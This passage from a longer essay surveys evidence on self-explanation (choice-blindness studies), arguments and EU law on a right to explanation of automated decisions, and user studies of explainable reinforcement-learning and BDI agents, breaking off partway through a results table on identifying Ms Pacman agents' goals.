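Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper is the best-known evidence that people's explanations of their own behaviour are often wrong. In one study it describes, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. From left to right, the pairs attracted 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the choices. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. In another study, students memorised pairs of words and then named examples of various products. Learning a pair such as "ocean" and "moon" doubled the share who gave a related answer, such as Tide detergent, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students tended to explain that Tide was well known or that their mothers used it.

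Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in these studies were working out what would be a plausible reason for anyone, not observing their own minds. As evidence, they cited experiments in which outsiders who had only a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it.

The stocking experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out in 2014 that a shopper may compare each pair with the one before and end up preferring the last. In that case, the explanation "These seemed better" would be true. People also don't always prefer the right-hand item. Dana Carney and Mahzarin Banaji found in 2012 that people choosing quickly tended to prefer whatever they had seen first.

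People's explanations are harder to defend in experiments on choice blindness. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to pick the more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had picked and asked why they had chosen it, but on some trials he used sleight of hand to give them the other one. People noticed no more than 26 per cent of these swaps. When they didn't notice, they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, and some cited features, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen didn't have. The researchers found hardly any difference between these explanations and those people gave for their real choices.

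The effect has held up outside the laboratory. In 2010, Hall and colleagues asked 180 shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, then had them taste their choice again after secretly swapping it for the other one. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. In 2012, the same researchers reversed some of 160 participants' written answers to moral questions, and 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Many then argued for the opposite of what they had said.

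People can do better with help. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but an interviewer first helped some participants recall in detail how they had chosen. Those participants noticed 80 per cent of the swaps. So people may have access to more of how they made a decision than they use when simply asked why.

Listeners don't always demand good reasons either. In 1978, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published an experiment in which someone asked each of 120 people at a library photocopier for permission to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The share who agreed was as follows.

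| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small request | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large request | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason is no better than the child's "because I preferred it", since everyone at a photocopier has to make copies. It still worked almost as well as the real one when the favour was small, but it had no effect when the favour was large.

We shouldn't put much weight on the exact figures, because only 15 people heard the small request with no reason and 15 heard it with the empty one. The gap between 60 and 93 per cent is five people. Valerie Folkes partly replicated the study in 1985 and found that the content of a reason could matter even for small requests. People were more willing to give way to someone who felt ill than to someone who just didn't want to wait. Those who heard "because I have to make copies" may have taken it as a sign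 of politeness or urgency, rather than agreeing without thinking.

### What this means for reasons and values

These experiments weaken one argument against expected value, which is that people find it unsatisfying as an explanation. People can be satisfied by a false reason, and sometimes by one that gives them no information, so their dissatisfaction with "it had the highest expected value" is poor evidence that it explains less.

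A value-based description of someone's choices can even be more accurate than the reason she gives. Suppose we had to bet on which stockings the next shopper would choose. Utilities fitted to the earlier choices would be highest for the pair on the right, and by betting on it we could expect to win about 40 per cent of the time. If we had instead listened to the earlier shoppers and looked for the finest knit, we could not have told the four pairs apart.

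But we couldn't learn from the fitted utilities whether the shopper liked things on the right, or whether the last pair she examined seemed softer to her. This was Thoma's objection, and it doesn't depend on people reporting their own reasons accurately. Davidson, too, allowed that the poisoner could be wrong about why he did it. The experiments count against believing whatever reason an agent gives, but they don't show that agents lack reasons, or that knowing the true reason would add nothing to what the utilities explain.

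Asking the shopper isn't enough to find out what made her choose a pair of stockings. We could also have her examine them from right to left. If she now chooses the pair on the left and still says it felt softer, she may well be telling the truth about how it felt, but we will know that the knit didn't make it feel that way.

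## Reasons owed to others: accountability, respect and law

Someone who loses a job or is refused a loan usually thinks she has a right to know why, and many philosophers and lawyers agree. Another person's decision has made her worse off, whereas a shopper who is wrong about why she chose a pair of stockings harms no one. If people do have this right, the demand for reasons is partly a moral claim, and we need to ask whether an expected value could satisfy it.

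### Resentment and gratitude

In his 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment", the philosopher P. F. Strawson discussed what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. He thought we have these attitudes in response to the good will, ill will or indifference that other people show us. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way.

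Suppose Jess goes to the hospital without warning anyone, and a colleague wastes an hour waiting for her at the meeting. He will probably forgive her if he hears that her father was in intensive care, but probably not if she went only to see a nurse she liked. He lost an hour either way, so he needs to know her motivating reason to decide how to feel about it.

Her colleague would learn more from a breakdown of the score than from hearing that going to the hospital scored higher than going to the meeting, which is true in both cases. Suppose the hospital scores 2 higher in each. In the first, reassuring her father counts for 10 and wasting her colleague's hour for −8. In the second, seeing the nurse counts for 2 and wasting his hour for 0. Part of having good will towards people is giving weight to their interests, and the breakdown shows how much weight she gave to her colleague's. So a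 value-based explanation can give him some of what he wants.

Strawson also described an "objective attitude", which we take towards small children and people with severe mental illness. We try to manage, treat or train them, and we don't resent their actions as we ordinarily would. We may still want to know why they did something, but we are looking for causes we can act on.

Strawson's account explains why people want to know the reasons of someone who has hurt them, but it doesn't show that anyone has a duty to give those reasons.

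### A justification for each person

T. M. Scanlon gives an account of this duty in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He thinks an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. To act rightly, we must be able to justify our actions to each person they affect.

In one of Scanlon's examples, Jones is receiving painful electric shocks after an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Unless we interrupt a World Cup match, he will have to wait an hour to be rescued. Suppose we count his hour of pain as −1,000 and each viewer's disappointment as −1. If more than 1,000 people are watching, leaving him there has the higher expected value. Scanlon thinks we must rescue Jones however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his. We couldn't justify leaving him there by telling him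 the total.

A defender of the total could reply that Jones's pain counted as much as anyone else's, which is also a way of respecting him. Scanlon doesn't have to reject expected value altogether. Suppose a vaccine will spare each of a million people a week of illness but will kill one of them, and nobody knows which one. Some of Scanlon's followers think we can justify the vaccine if it is a good bet for each person beforehand. They calculate each person's expected value separately and never add one person's gains to another's. Others object that the person who dies will lose far more than anyone else gains.

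The political philosopher Rainer Forst holds that everyone has a basic right to justification, which means that those who exercise power over people must be able to give them reasons that are reciprocal and general. Reasons are reciprocal if nobody claims a privilege that they deny to others or assumes that others share their values, and general if they take account of the objections of everyone affected. For example, a borrower needn't care about a bank's profits, but she might accept a rule that banks lend only to people who are likely to repay, because she would want a bank that held her savings to follow it.

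Scanlon and Forst write mainly about justifications, whereas Jess's colleague wanted to know her motivating reason. If a bank clerk refuses a woman a loan out of prejudice, she has good reason to resent him even if the bank later finds that she couldn't have afforded it.

### Treating the decider as rational

Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that when we ask for reasons, we treat whoever made the decision as a rational being like ourselves. Automated systems now help to decide who gets a mortgage or parole, but Taylor thinks asking them for their reasons makes no more sense than asking a cloud why it rained on us. She suggests that we judge these systems by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, we can object to that without knowing how it reached its decisions.

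Taylor accepts that people have good grounds for wanting reasons. Suppose a lender refuses a mortgage and tells the applicant that her lack of a long loan history made the difference. She now knows what to change, but she may want to know why loan history matters. A long history might show that someone handles credit responsibly, or it might just be more common among wealthy people. The second would be a less fair basis for refusing her. She can't tell which it is just from knowing that a longer history would have changed the result.

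But the applicant is asking the lender for its reasons, not the software, and someone at the lender decided to use loan history or a system that takes it into account. Taylor agrees that a system may reflect a company's reasons, but points out that companies often keep these secret. That seems a better argument for making companies disclose their reasons than for no longer asking for them. Her argument is stronger when a system has found a pattern in past loans that nobody understands. The lender's only reason for using the pattern may then be that it predicts repayment, which would be true of any pattern that worked.

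Outcomes are also more useful for judging a lender than for helping an applicant. We might learn from the approval rates that the lender turns away too many poor people, but not whether it should have turned away a particular applicant. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect fairness and people's control over their own lives.

### Why public bodies give reasons

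Courts and government departments often have a legal duty to give reasons for their decisions. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, identify four purposes of giving reasons in law:

- It improves decisions. An official who has to write down why she refused a permit is likely to think more carefully about it.
- It makes appeals possible. The applicant can see what to dispute and whether an appeal is likely to succeed.
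- It shows respect. The official treats the applicant as someone who can understand and criticise the decision, and acts as a rational agent herself.
- It supports the official's authority. People are more willing to accept decisions when they know the reasons, and can plan around them.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who pointed out that a reason is usually broader than the decision it supports. If a council refuses to license a club because it has no fire exit, the owner can add one and apply again, and other owners know they need one too. If the council says only that refusing scored 8 and granting scored 7, it hasn't committed itself to anything an owner could hold it to.

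Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that explanations generated by software can serve the first three purposes. Having to explain a decision afterwards doesn't make a program decide more carefully. They think such explanations could serve the fourth very well, and they worry that a persuasive explanation could make people accept a bad decision.

This is probably too pessimistic about the first purpose, since people choose and design these systems. If a department had to tell applicants that their postcode had counted against them, it might decide not to use postcodes. Sarid and Ben-Zvi share the concern about respect in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, arguing that giving people adequate reasons is an important part of respecting their agency, and that public bodies compromise this respect when they rely on predictions nobody can explain.

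Still, the law doesn't require everyone who makes an important decision to give reasons. Jurors usually give none for their verdict, and they have to persuade one another instead.

### A formula is not enough

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that significantly affect them and rest solely on automated processing.

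A woman in Austria, known in court as CK, relied on this right when a mobile phone company refused her a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring firm, had automatically assessed her as a poor credit risk. It told her only that it had weighted certain social and demographic facts about her equally. The score it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good. One Austrian court found this explanation inadequate, but the firm told her nothing more. Another court then asked the EU's highest court what the firm had to disclose.

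The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025) that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm "actually applied" to their data. The firm can't satisfy this by handing over a complex mathematical formula or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also can't refuse on the ground that its calculations are too complicated. The court reasoned that people can't fully use their right to contest such decisions if they don't understand the reasons for them.

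The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. Suppose a firm gives people 2 points for each year of age over 18 and 4 points for each year at their current address, and requires 40 points for a contract. A 26-year-old woman who moved in a year ago has 16 + 4 = 20 points. With six years at her address, she would have had 16 + 24 = 40, so the firm could tell her that she would have passed if she had moved in five years earlier. This explanation is easier to understand than the formula, and she can check whether the firm has the right move-in date.

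But she would also have passed if she had been ten years older. She might object to that much more strongly, so the firm has an incentive to mention only her address. The court's ruling gives her some protection because the firm must also let her understand which of her data it used. Neither fact explains why the firm counts age or time at an address at all, which is what Taylor's mortgage applicant wanted to know.

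The ruling also requires the explanation to be faithful. CK had received a favourable score that didn't match the refusal, and the court held that the firm must explain how it had reached the result it actually used. If the firm thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much CK may see. The court also ruled that an Austrian law generally letting trade secrets override the right of access was incompatible with the GDPR.

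### Article 86 of the AI Act

People often make the final decision themselves after consulting an AI system, and the EU's AI Act includes a right to explanation for some of these cases. The law firm Osborne Clarke sets out the current wording in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers. If a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, and she considers that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

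Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 delayed many of the rules on high-risk systems, but the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) that it didn't change the Act's general starting date. The delay affects three sections of Chapter III, which will apply to the listed systems from 2 December 2027 (Council of the European Union, final text, 2026). Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the delay doesn't affect it.

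Article 86 may not help many people until the delayed sections of the Act apply, because those sections include the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The amended Act also covers operators of high-risk systems introduced before the delayed date only if the systems' designs change significantly after it. Taken literally, this seems to exempt systems already in use. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make theirs comply. A court may have to decide whether anyone can use Article 86 in the meantime.

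The right that CK relied on hasn't changed. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation last summer, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

### Against a general right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision. They consider a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, a right based on the idea that governments must justify themselves to citizens, and a right to an explanation of a whole decision-making system. They think each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what we want from it. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions elsewhere in public policy.

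They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a general right. But most decisions may also be correct without an appeal, and people still need a way to challenge the others. Someone who has been denied a loan can't know in advance whether hers is one of the rare cases.

Cost also matters. Suppose that each explanation costs a company €2, and that one in 1,000 reveals a mistake that nobody would otherwise have found. The company spends €2,000 to find each mistake. This might be worthwhile for mortgages but not for phone contracts. But if Forst is right, cost isn't the only test, because a company might owe its customers a justification even when it has made no mistake.

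Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases another defence of the right on informed self-advocacy, her term for the ability to look after one's own interests when dealing with institutions. People need to know an institution's rules so they can plan ahead, and how it applied those rules so they can hold it to account. This argument covers human bureaucracies as well as algorithms, so it avoids the objection that it singles out automated decisions. It also gives people who were correctly refused a reason to want an explanation, since they may be able to do better next time.

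### Avoiding explanations

People who use AI systems don't always want to know how the systems work. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes an experiment by the economist Alex Chan. Participants acted as loan officers and decided how to divide a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had classified one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80 per cent of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45 per cent chose to see an explanation of the scores when offered one.

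Some participants earned a larger bonus if the borrowers repaid. They were more likely than others to look at the scores but also more likely to avoid the explanations, especially if they knew that the explanations might involve race and gender. In one version, which drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people whose pay didn't depend on repayment. When Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, the difference almost disappeared. So these participants seem to have been avoiding evidence of discrimination rather than explanations in general.

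In a second experiment, Chan asked people how much they would pay to learn whether a gap in employment had caused a borrower to be labelled high-risk. He then told them that the borrower had spent the gap studying for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because they now knew not to trust the label if the gap had caused it. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6 per cent, and it rose only when he guided them through the reasoning.

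These results don't show that explanations are unimportant, because the participants were lenders, not borrowers, and some had a financial interest in not knowing. If anything, the results support giving the right to the person affected by the decision, as the GDPR does, instead of relying on the decision-maker's curiosity.

### Explaining the decision instead of the machine

Some philosophers think we shouldn't require explanations from an AI system that is accurate enough. Alex London, for example, points out that doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. If we insist on an explainable system that misses more illnesses, patients will suffer.

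In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) replies that even if we care only about outcomes, an accurate system may not lead to good decisions. In one study he cites, people trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right 55.5 per cent of the time without help. Those advised by a system that was 86 per cent accurate were right only 53.9 per cent of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another study, of 181 recruiters, those with an 85 per cent accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one.

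He also argues that we need explanations to correct mistakes, since someone may accept all the facts behind a decision but still object to how the decision-maker reasoned from them. He agrees with Vredenburgh that people should be able to steer what happens to them, even if this doesn't improve the results.

Buijsman acknowledges that the evidence that explanations would improve decisions is limited. In most experiments, standard explanations of an AI's output made little or no difference to how well people decided. He points out that these explanations didn't help people predict what the system would do, so people probably hadn't understood it. In a few studies, explanations designed for a particular task did reduce people's reliance on bad advice. His argument from outcomes therefore mostly supports better explanations than we can currently give.

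Buijsman thinks we must be able to explain the final decision, but that we can often do this without explaining the AI. For example, one system for detecting sepsis suggests which tests a doctor should run, and the doctor then makes a diagnosis from the results. She can give her reasons without mentioning the system. Buijsman therefore doesn't conclude that we should stop using opaque systems.

His other examples include a health insurer that uses an AI system to score each claim. The insurer pays high-scoring claims automatically and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without the AI's help, so a person can explain every rejection.

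This may not satisfy everyone whose claim the insurer rejects. Suppose two claims have the same weakness. The system gives one a high score, and the insurer pays it automatically. It gives the other a low score, so an employee reviews it, notices the weakness and rejects the claim. She can give a good reason for her decision. But if the second claimant asks why the insurer paid the first claim and not his, the answer depends on the scores, which nobody may be able to explain. The insurer regularly checks its automatic payments, so it might eventually find that it should have rejected the first claim too. Even then, the second claimant wouldn't know why only his claim got a closer look at the start.

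## Which explanations people accept from machines: the experiments

Engineers can build some automated agents to explain their own actions, and researchers have tested several kinds of explanation on people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), which deals with agents trained by reward. Many XRL papers don't test their explanations on people. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review of 74 papers, only 16 of which included a user study.

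Researchers who do test explanations on people measure different things. Some ask whether people like an explanation, and others whether it makes them trust the agent. Fewer test whether it helps people describe the agent or predict its actions. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Three ways to explain an action

The simplest way to explain the choice of an agent trained by reinforcement learning is to report its Q-values, the total future reward it expects from each action. Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a crossing, and slowing down has a Q-value of 4 while keeping its speed has a Q-value of 2. Like the umbrella's 8 against 7, these totals don't show what the car expected to gain by slowing down.

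We can find out more if the designers reward the car separately for safety and for saving time. Its reward at each step is the sum of the two. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so we can split the Q-values in the same way:

Q(s, a) = Q_safety(s, a) + Q_time(s, a)

With more sources of reward, this becomes Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), where c stands for each source. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) gives a short proof that also covers sources with different weights. Each Q_c is the reward expected from one source if the car goes on acting to maximise the total. So Q_time is the time reward the car can expect while also taking account of safety, which may be less than it could get by pursuing speed alone.

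| | Safety | Time | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow down | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Keep speed | 1 | 1 | 2 |

By slowing down, the car gained 5 in safety and lost 3 in time.

We can also split the value by when the rewards arrive, as *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) proposes. The car might expect a reward of -1 for time in each of the next two seconds and the 6 for safety in the third, when it reaches the crossing.

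Splitting an agent's value by reward would partly solve the problem of Davidson's poisoner. If the agent had separate rewards for ending Charles's pain and for getting him out of the way, we could see how much each contributed to its choice. But Davidson thought the poisoner might act on only one of his reasons, and an agent that always adds up its rewards never does that.

The designers also have to decide what the sources are. A single safety score might combine the safety of pedestrians and passengers, and then we couldn't separate the two. We also couldn't learn from a safety score of 6 that someone was about to step into the road, which is the reason a human driver would probably give.

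A different kind of agent can mention facts like that. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents store information about their situation as "beliefs" and follow plans that their programmers have arranged in a tree of goals and smaller goals. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the example of an agent whose goal is to get coffee. It has three ways to do so:

- It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen, using its own staff card or a colleague's.
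- It can get free and decent coffee from Ann's office, if Ann is there.
- It can buy good but expensive coffee from a shop, if it has money.

Suppose Ann is out, the agent has money, and both staff cards are available. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. If someone asks why it fetched its own card, a program works out the answer from the tree. The program looks for desires among the goals the action served and finds that the agent wanted kitchen coffee. It leaves out the wider goal of getting coffee because the narrower one is more informative.

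The program then looks for beliefs that made the action possible or ruled out an alternative. The agent believed that it had its own card, that a staff card was available and that Ann wasn't in her office. Finally, the program looks for options the agent could have taken but didn't, which it reports as "valuings". The agent preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee. Beliefs, desires and valuings are the three kinds of reason in Malle's theory of everyday explanation.

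This answer has six parts, more than someone needs if they only wondered why the agent hadn't borrowed a card. A contrastive explanation answers that narrower question by leaving out whatever doesn't help explain the choice between the two cards. The only two parts left are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred using that to using a colleague's. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to see how much this shortens explanations. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive one hardly grew as the full one got longer.

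The explanation "It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee" still resembles the child's explanation for swapping a card, "because I preferred it". Winikoff notes that programmers can add information about what each option offers, so the agent could mention the price. The explanation would then include a feature of the coffee that mattered to the choice, which Thoma found missing from fine-grained preferences.

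### What people expect and prefer

In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) asked 180 people in Britain what explanations they would expect from a household robot. Each person saw a picture of one of three robots, ranging from a machine with a gripper to one that looked almost human, and explained ten of its actions. People mentioned mental capacities such as thinking, wanting or perceiving in 64 per cent of explanations for the least human-looking robot, and in 72 and 74 per cent for the other two.

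These figures depend on how the researchers classified the answers. They counted "The fridge was empty" as a reference to perception, because the robot would have had to perceive the fridge. But someone could give this answer while thinking only about the fridge, as Perner and colleagues believe small children do. Of the 1,800 explanations, four referred to the robot's feelings, and only two mentioned something else the robot could have done. People may have had alternatives in mind, but they didn't seem to expect robots to mention them.

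The explanations that people expect may not be the ones they like best. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, tested this more directly. They asked 54 people to write about the behaviour of a blue car in short animated scenes. In one scene, for example, the car turns right and stops for pedestrians. The writers answered several questions about each scene:

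- For an explanation by purpose, they said why the car took these actions over others to reach its goal.
- For an explanation by mechanism, they said how the scene influenced the car.
- For a counterfactual explanation, they described changes to the scene that would make the car act differently.

Another 382 people then rated 986 of these explanations. Five to seven people rated each one on how satisfying, complete and detailed it was. On average, they rated explanations by purpose and by mechanism slightly but reliably above counterfactual ones. Longer explanations tended to get higher ratings, but length can't explain this result because the counterfactual explanations were the longest.

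Explanations by purpose did no better than explanations by mechanism. In the scene with the pedestrians, an explanation that the car wanted to obey the law and keep them safe scored 4.8 out of 5, while an explanation that it was influenced by the sharp turn and by two pedestrians waiting to cross scored 4.78. Gyevnar and colleagues class the second explanation as a mechanism, but it includes a consideration that a human driver might give as her motivating reason. So the study doesn't show that people would rather hear a goal than a reason.

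The best predictor of a high rating was how much people thought an explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions. This was true whichever question the writer had answered. However, the same people rated the explanations and judged how much they referred to goals, so those who liked an explanation may have been more inclined to see references to goals in it.

Half of the writers had read that the blue car was self-driving, and the rest only that it was a car. This made no detectable difference to the ratings or to how much the explanations seemed to refer to goals. The writers therefore seem to have explained both kinds of car in much the same way. But the questions for the raters always described the car as self-driving, so we can't tell whether people would judge the same explanation differently if they thought a human was driving.

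In earlier studies, counterfactual explanations had done better. In one that Gyevnar and colleagues cite, people considered a program that judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive. They were more satisfied when told that the person would have been under the limit after three units of alcohol than when told that five units had put the person over it. That program follows a simple rule, and a counterfactual helps show where the limit is. A car in traffic responds to many things at once, so knowing one change that would have altered its behaviour may not tell us much about how it responds to the others.

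A counterfactual explanation describes a different situation ("If there had been no pedestrians, the car would have kept going"), while a contrastive one compares two actions in the same situation ("It stopped instead of swerving because there was a cyclist alongside"). To elicit purposes, Gyevnar and colleagues asked why the car took these actions over different ones, which is a contrastive question. Their results therefore don't count against contrastive explanations.

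Winikoff compared contrastive explanations with full ones, using descriptions of a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. Excluding careless or inconsistent answers left 104 participants. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two, and had no clear preference in the other two.

One of the scenarios in which people preferred the full explanation shows how a contrast can go wrong. The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation gave the reason it hadn't flipped the pancake by throwing it. This left out the fact that the pancake was ready to be flipped, so it wouldn't have answered someone wondering why the robot flipped it at that moment. Winikoff suggests letting users name the alternative themselves.

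### What makes people trust a machine

The people in Winikoff's study also rated how much they trusted each system. Some had seen full explanations, some contrastive ones, and some none. On a five-point scale, the median rating for the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. People therefore trusted the systems more after contrastive explanations, even though they hadn't consistently preferred those explanations.

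But neither kind of explanation reliably produced more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who had seen the full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who had seen none. Winikoff suggests that the explanations may have been too long or complicated. People may also have disagreed with something in them. Someone who assumes that the coffee agent has a good reason for going to the kitchen may think less of it after learning that it prefers bad free coffee to good coffee from a shop.

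If so, a loss of trust wouldn't always mean that the explanation had failed. We usually want people to trust a system when it deserves it, and an honest explanation can reveal that it doesn't. Gyevnar and colleagues asked people whether an explanation helped them judge when to trust the car, which is closer to what we want to know. They found only weak evidence that explanations by purpose or mechanism did better than counterfactual ones. People can also be wrong about whether an explanation has improved their judgement.

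Bare numbers can raise people's opinion of a machine without giving them information they can use. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in Explainable AI*, showed videos of three robots to 96 students on an AI course and 53 people with no background in AI. The robots had to cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. All three took the same steps, based on the same Q-values, and people saw each robot succeed once and fail once.

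The robots differed only in how they "thought out loud". One gave reasons for its moves in everyday language, another only announced them ("I will move right"), and the third displayed its Q-values. Ehsan and colleagues didn't say what these numbers were or which number belonged to which action.

Overall, people ranked the robot that gave reasons highest and the one that displayed numbers lowest. But the students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand, yet more intelligent, than the one that announced its moves. Many thought they could use the numbers to work out what had gone wrong when the robot failed. Some people without a background in AI were impressed because they could not understand the numbers. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent".

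This isn't a fair test of explanations by expected value, since even an expert would struggle with numbers that have no labels.

The robot that people liked best got its remarks from a separate program, which imitated what a person might say in the same position and didn't report how the robot had decided. The robot also made jokes, which several people mentioned when they explained why they found it friendly. People gave the lowest rank to the only explanation that displayed what the robot had used to decide.

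Trust is harder to keep when a machine does something people think is wrong. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with a total of 3,596 participants, on robots that had to break one norm to follow another. The experiments compared ordinary explanations with justifications, which also included the norms or values that the action upheld. Suppose a care robot tells a woman that her father has fallen, although he had asked it not to. The robot could explain that it told her because he fell, and could justify telling her by adding that his safety mattered more than keeping his secret.

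Justifications reduced people's disapproval and restored their trust more than explanations did, even when people thought the robot should have followed the other norm. They still blamed it for the particular thing it had done wrong, so a justification doesn't seem to work simply by persuading people that the action was right.

An earlier study, *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019), let people question a robot step by step. In one exchange, a person asks why the robot didn't simply leave a shop with everything it was holding, then how it would have done that, what rules it would have broken and how that would have been worse. In its answers, the robot compares two courses of action by the rules each would break, much as a contrastive explanation compares them by the agent's preferences. The style of the robot's answers affected how intelligible people found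 them and how much they trusted the robot.

A robot can gain trust in this way whether or not the norm it cites played any part in its decision. If the care robot's designers had programmed it to report every fall, "his safety mattered more" might be a good justification, but it would be the designers' reason for the rule, not something the robot had weighed. We can't tell from people's trust ratings whether they noticed the difference.

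### Whether people understand the agent better

Researchers can test whether an explanation has taught people anything by asking questions that have right answers. In an early study of this kind, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 students who had never taken an AI course watched an agent play a simple war game. The agent had to attack one of four objects at each turn. It had six sources of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort or a friendly one, and chose its target by adding up their expected values.

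All the students saw what the agent did. One group also saw a bar for the expected reward from each source. Another saw maps showing which features of the game most affected these expected rewards, such as an object's health or whether it was an enemy. A third saw both, and the rest saw neither. Before each of 14 moves, the students predicted what the agent would attack, and at the end they described how it made its decisions.

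Students who saw both kinds of explanation, the bars and the maps, described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. Students who saw the bars, with or without the maps, also did better than those who didn't. The evidence that the maps helped was weaker.

The bars also revealed a flaw in the agent's estimates. During training, it had sometimes chosen targets at random and hit its own side. Its estimates therefore included penalties for harming friends, even when it was attacking enemies and no longer chose at random. Eight students noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars. Splitting the value helped here because the agent's total score for an attack wouldn't show that it included a mistaken penalty for hitting a friend.

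The explanations didn't consistently help people predict the agent's next move. On one turn, 77 per cent of the students wrongly expected it to attack an enemy tank that was threatening a friend, and most of those who got it right had seen the bars. But on three other turns, the students who saw both explanations did worst and those who saw neither did best. On one of these turns, several students with no explanation correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some who had seen both explanations tried to consider too much. No group's predictions improved over the course of the game.

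Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether people could tell which rewards an agent prioritized. They used a simulated car on a motorway with 127 participants and the game Pacman with 159. Some participants saw short videos of the agent, while others saw still pictures with bars showing the value from each source of reward. The researchers showed either typical moments or moments when the choice of action made a large difference.

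In both settings, people who saw the bars were better at saying which of two rewards had priority. For example, one car earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Without bars, 18 per cent of answers about it were correct with videos of typical moments and 26 per cent with videos of important ones. With bars, the figures were 44 and 55 per cent respectively. But people who saw the bars weren't more confident or more satisfied than people who saw videos of important moments, so they didn't seem to notice how much the bars had helped.

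Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the test may have favored the bars. People asked whether a car gives more weight to speed or to changing lanes can read most of the answer from a bar for each. In the real world, we might also want to know what the car will do on an icy road, and there may be no bar for that.

In October 2025, Towers and colleagues tested whether people could identify an agent's goal from explanations of its decisions. They trained agents to play Ms Pacman, each with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, or losing a life as quickly as possible. They then showed 100 people four kinds of explanation and asked each person four questions per kind about which goal an agent had. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. People also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each kind of explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal.

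| Explanation | Correct answers | Rating for understanding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
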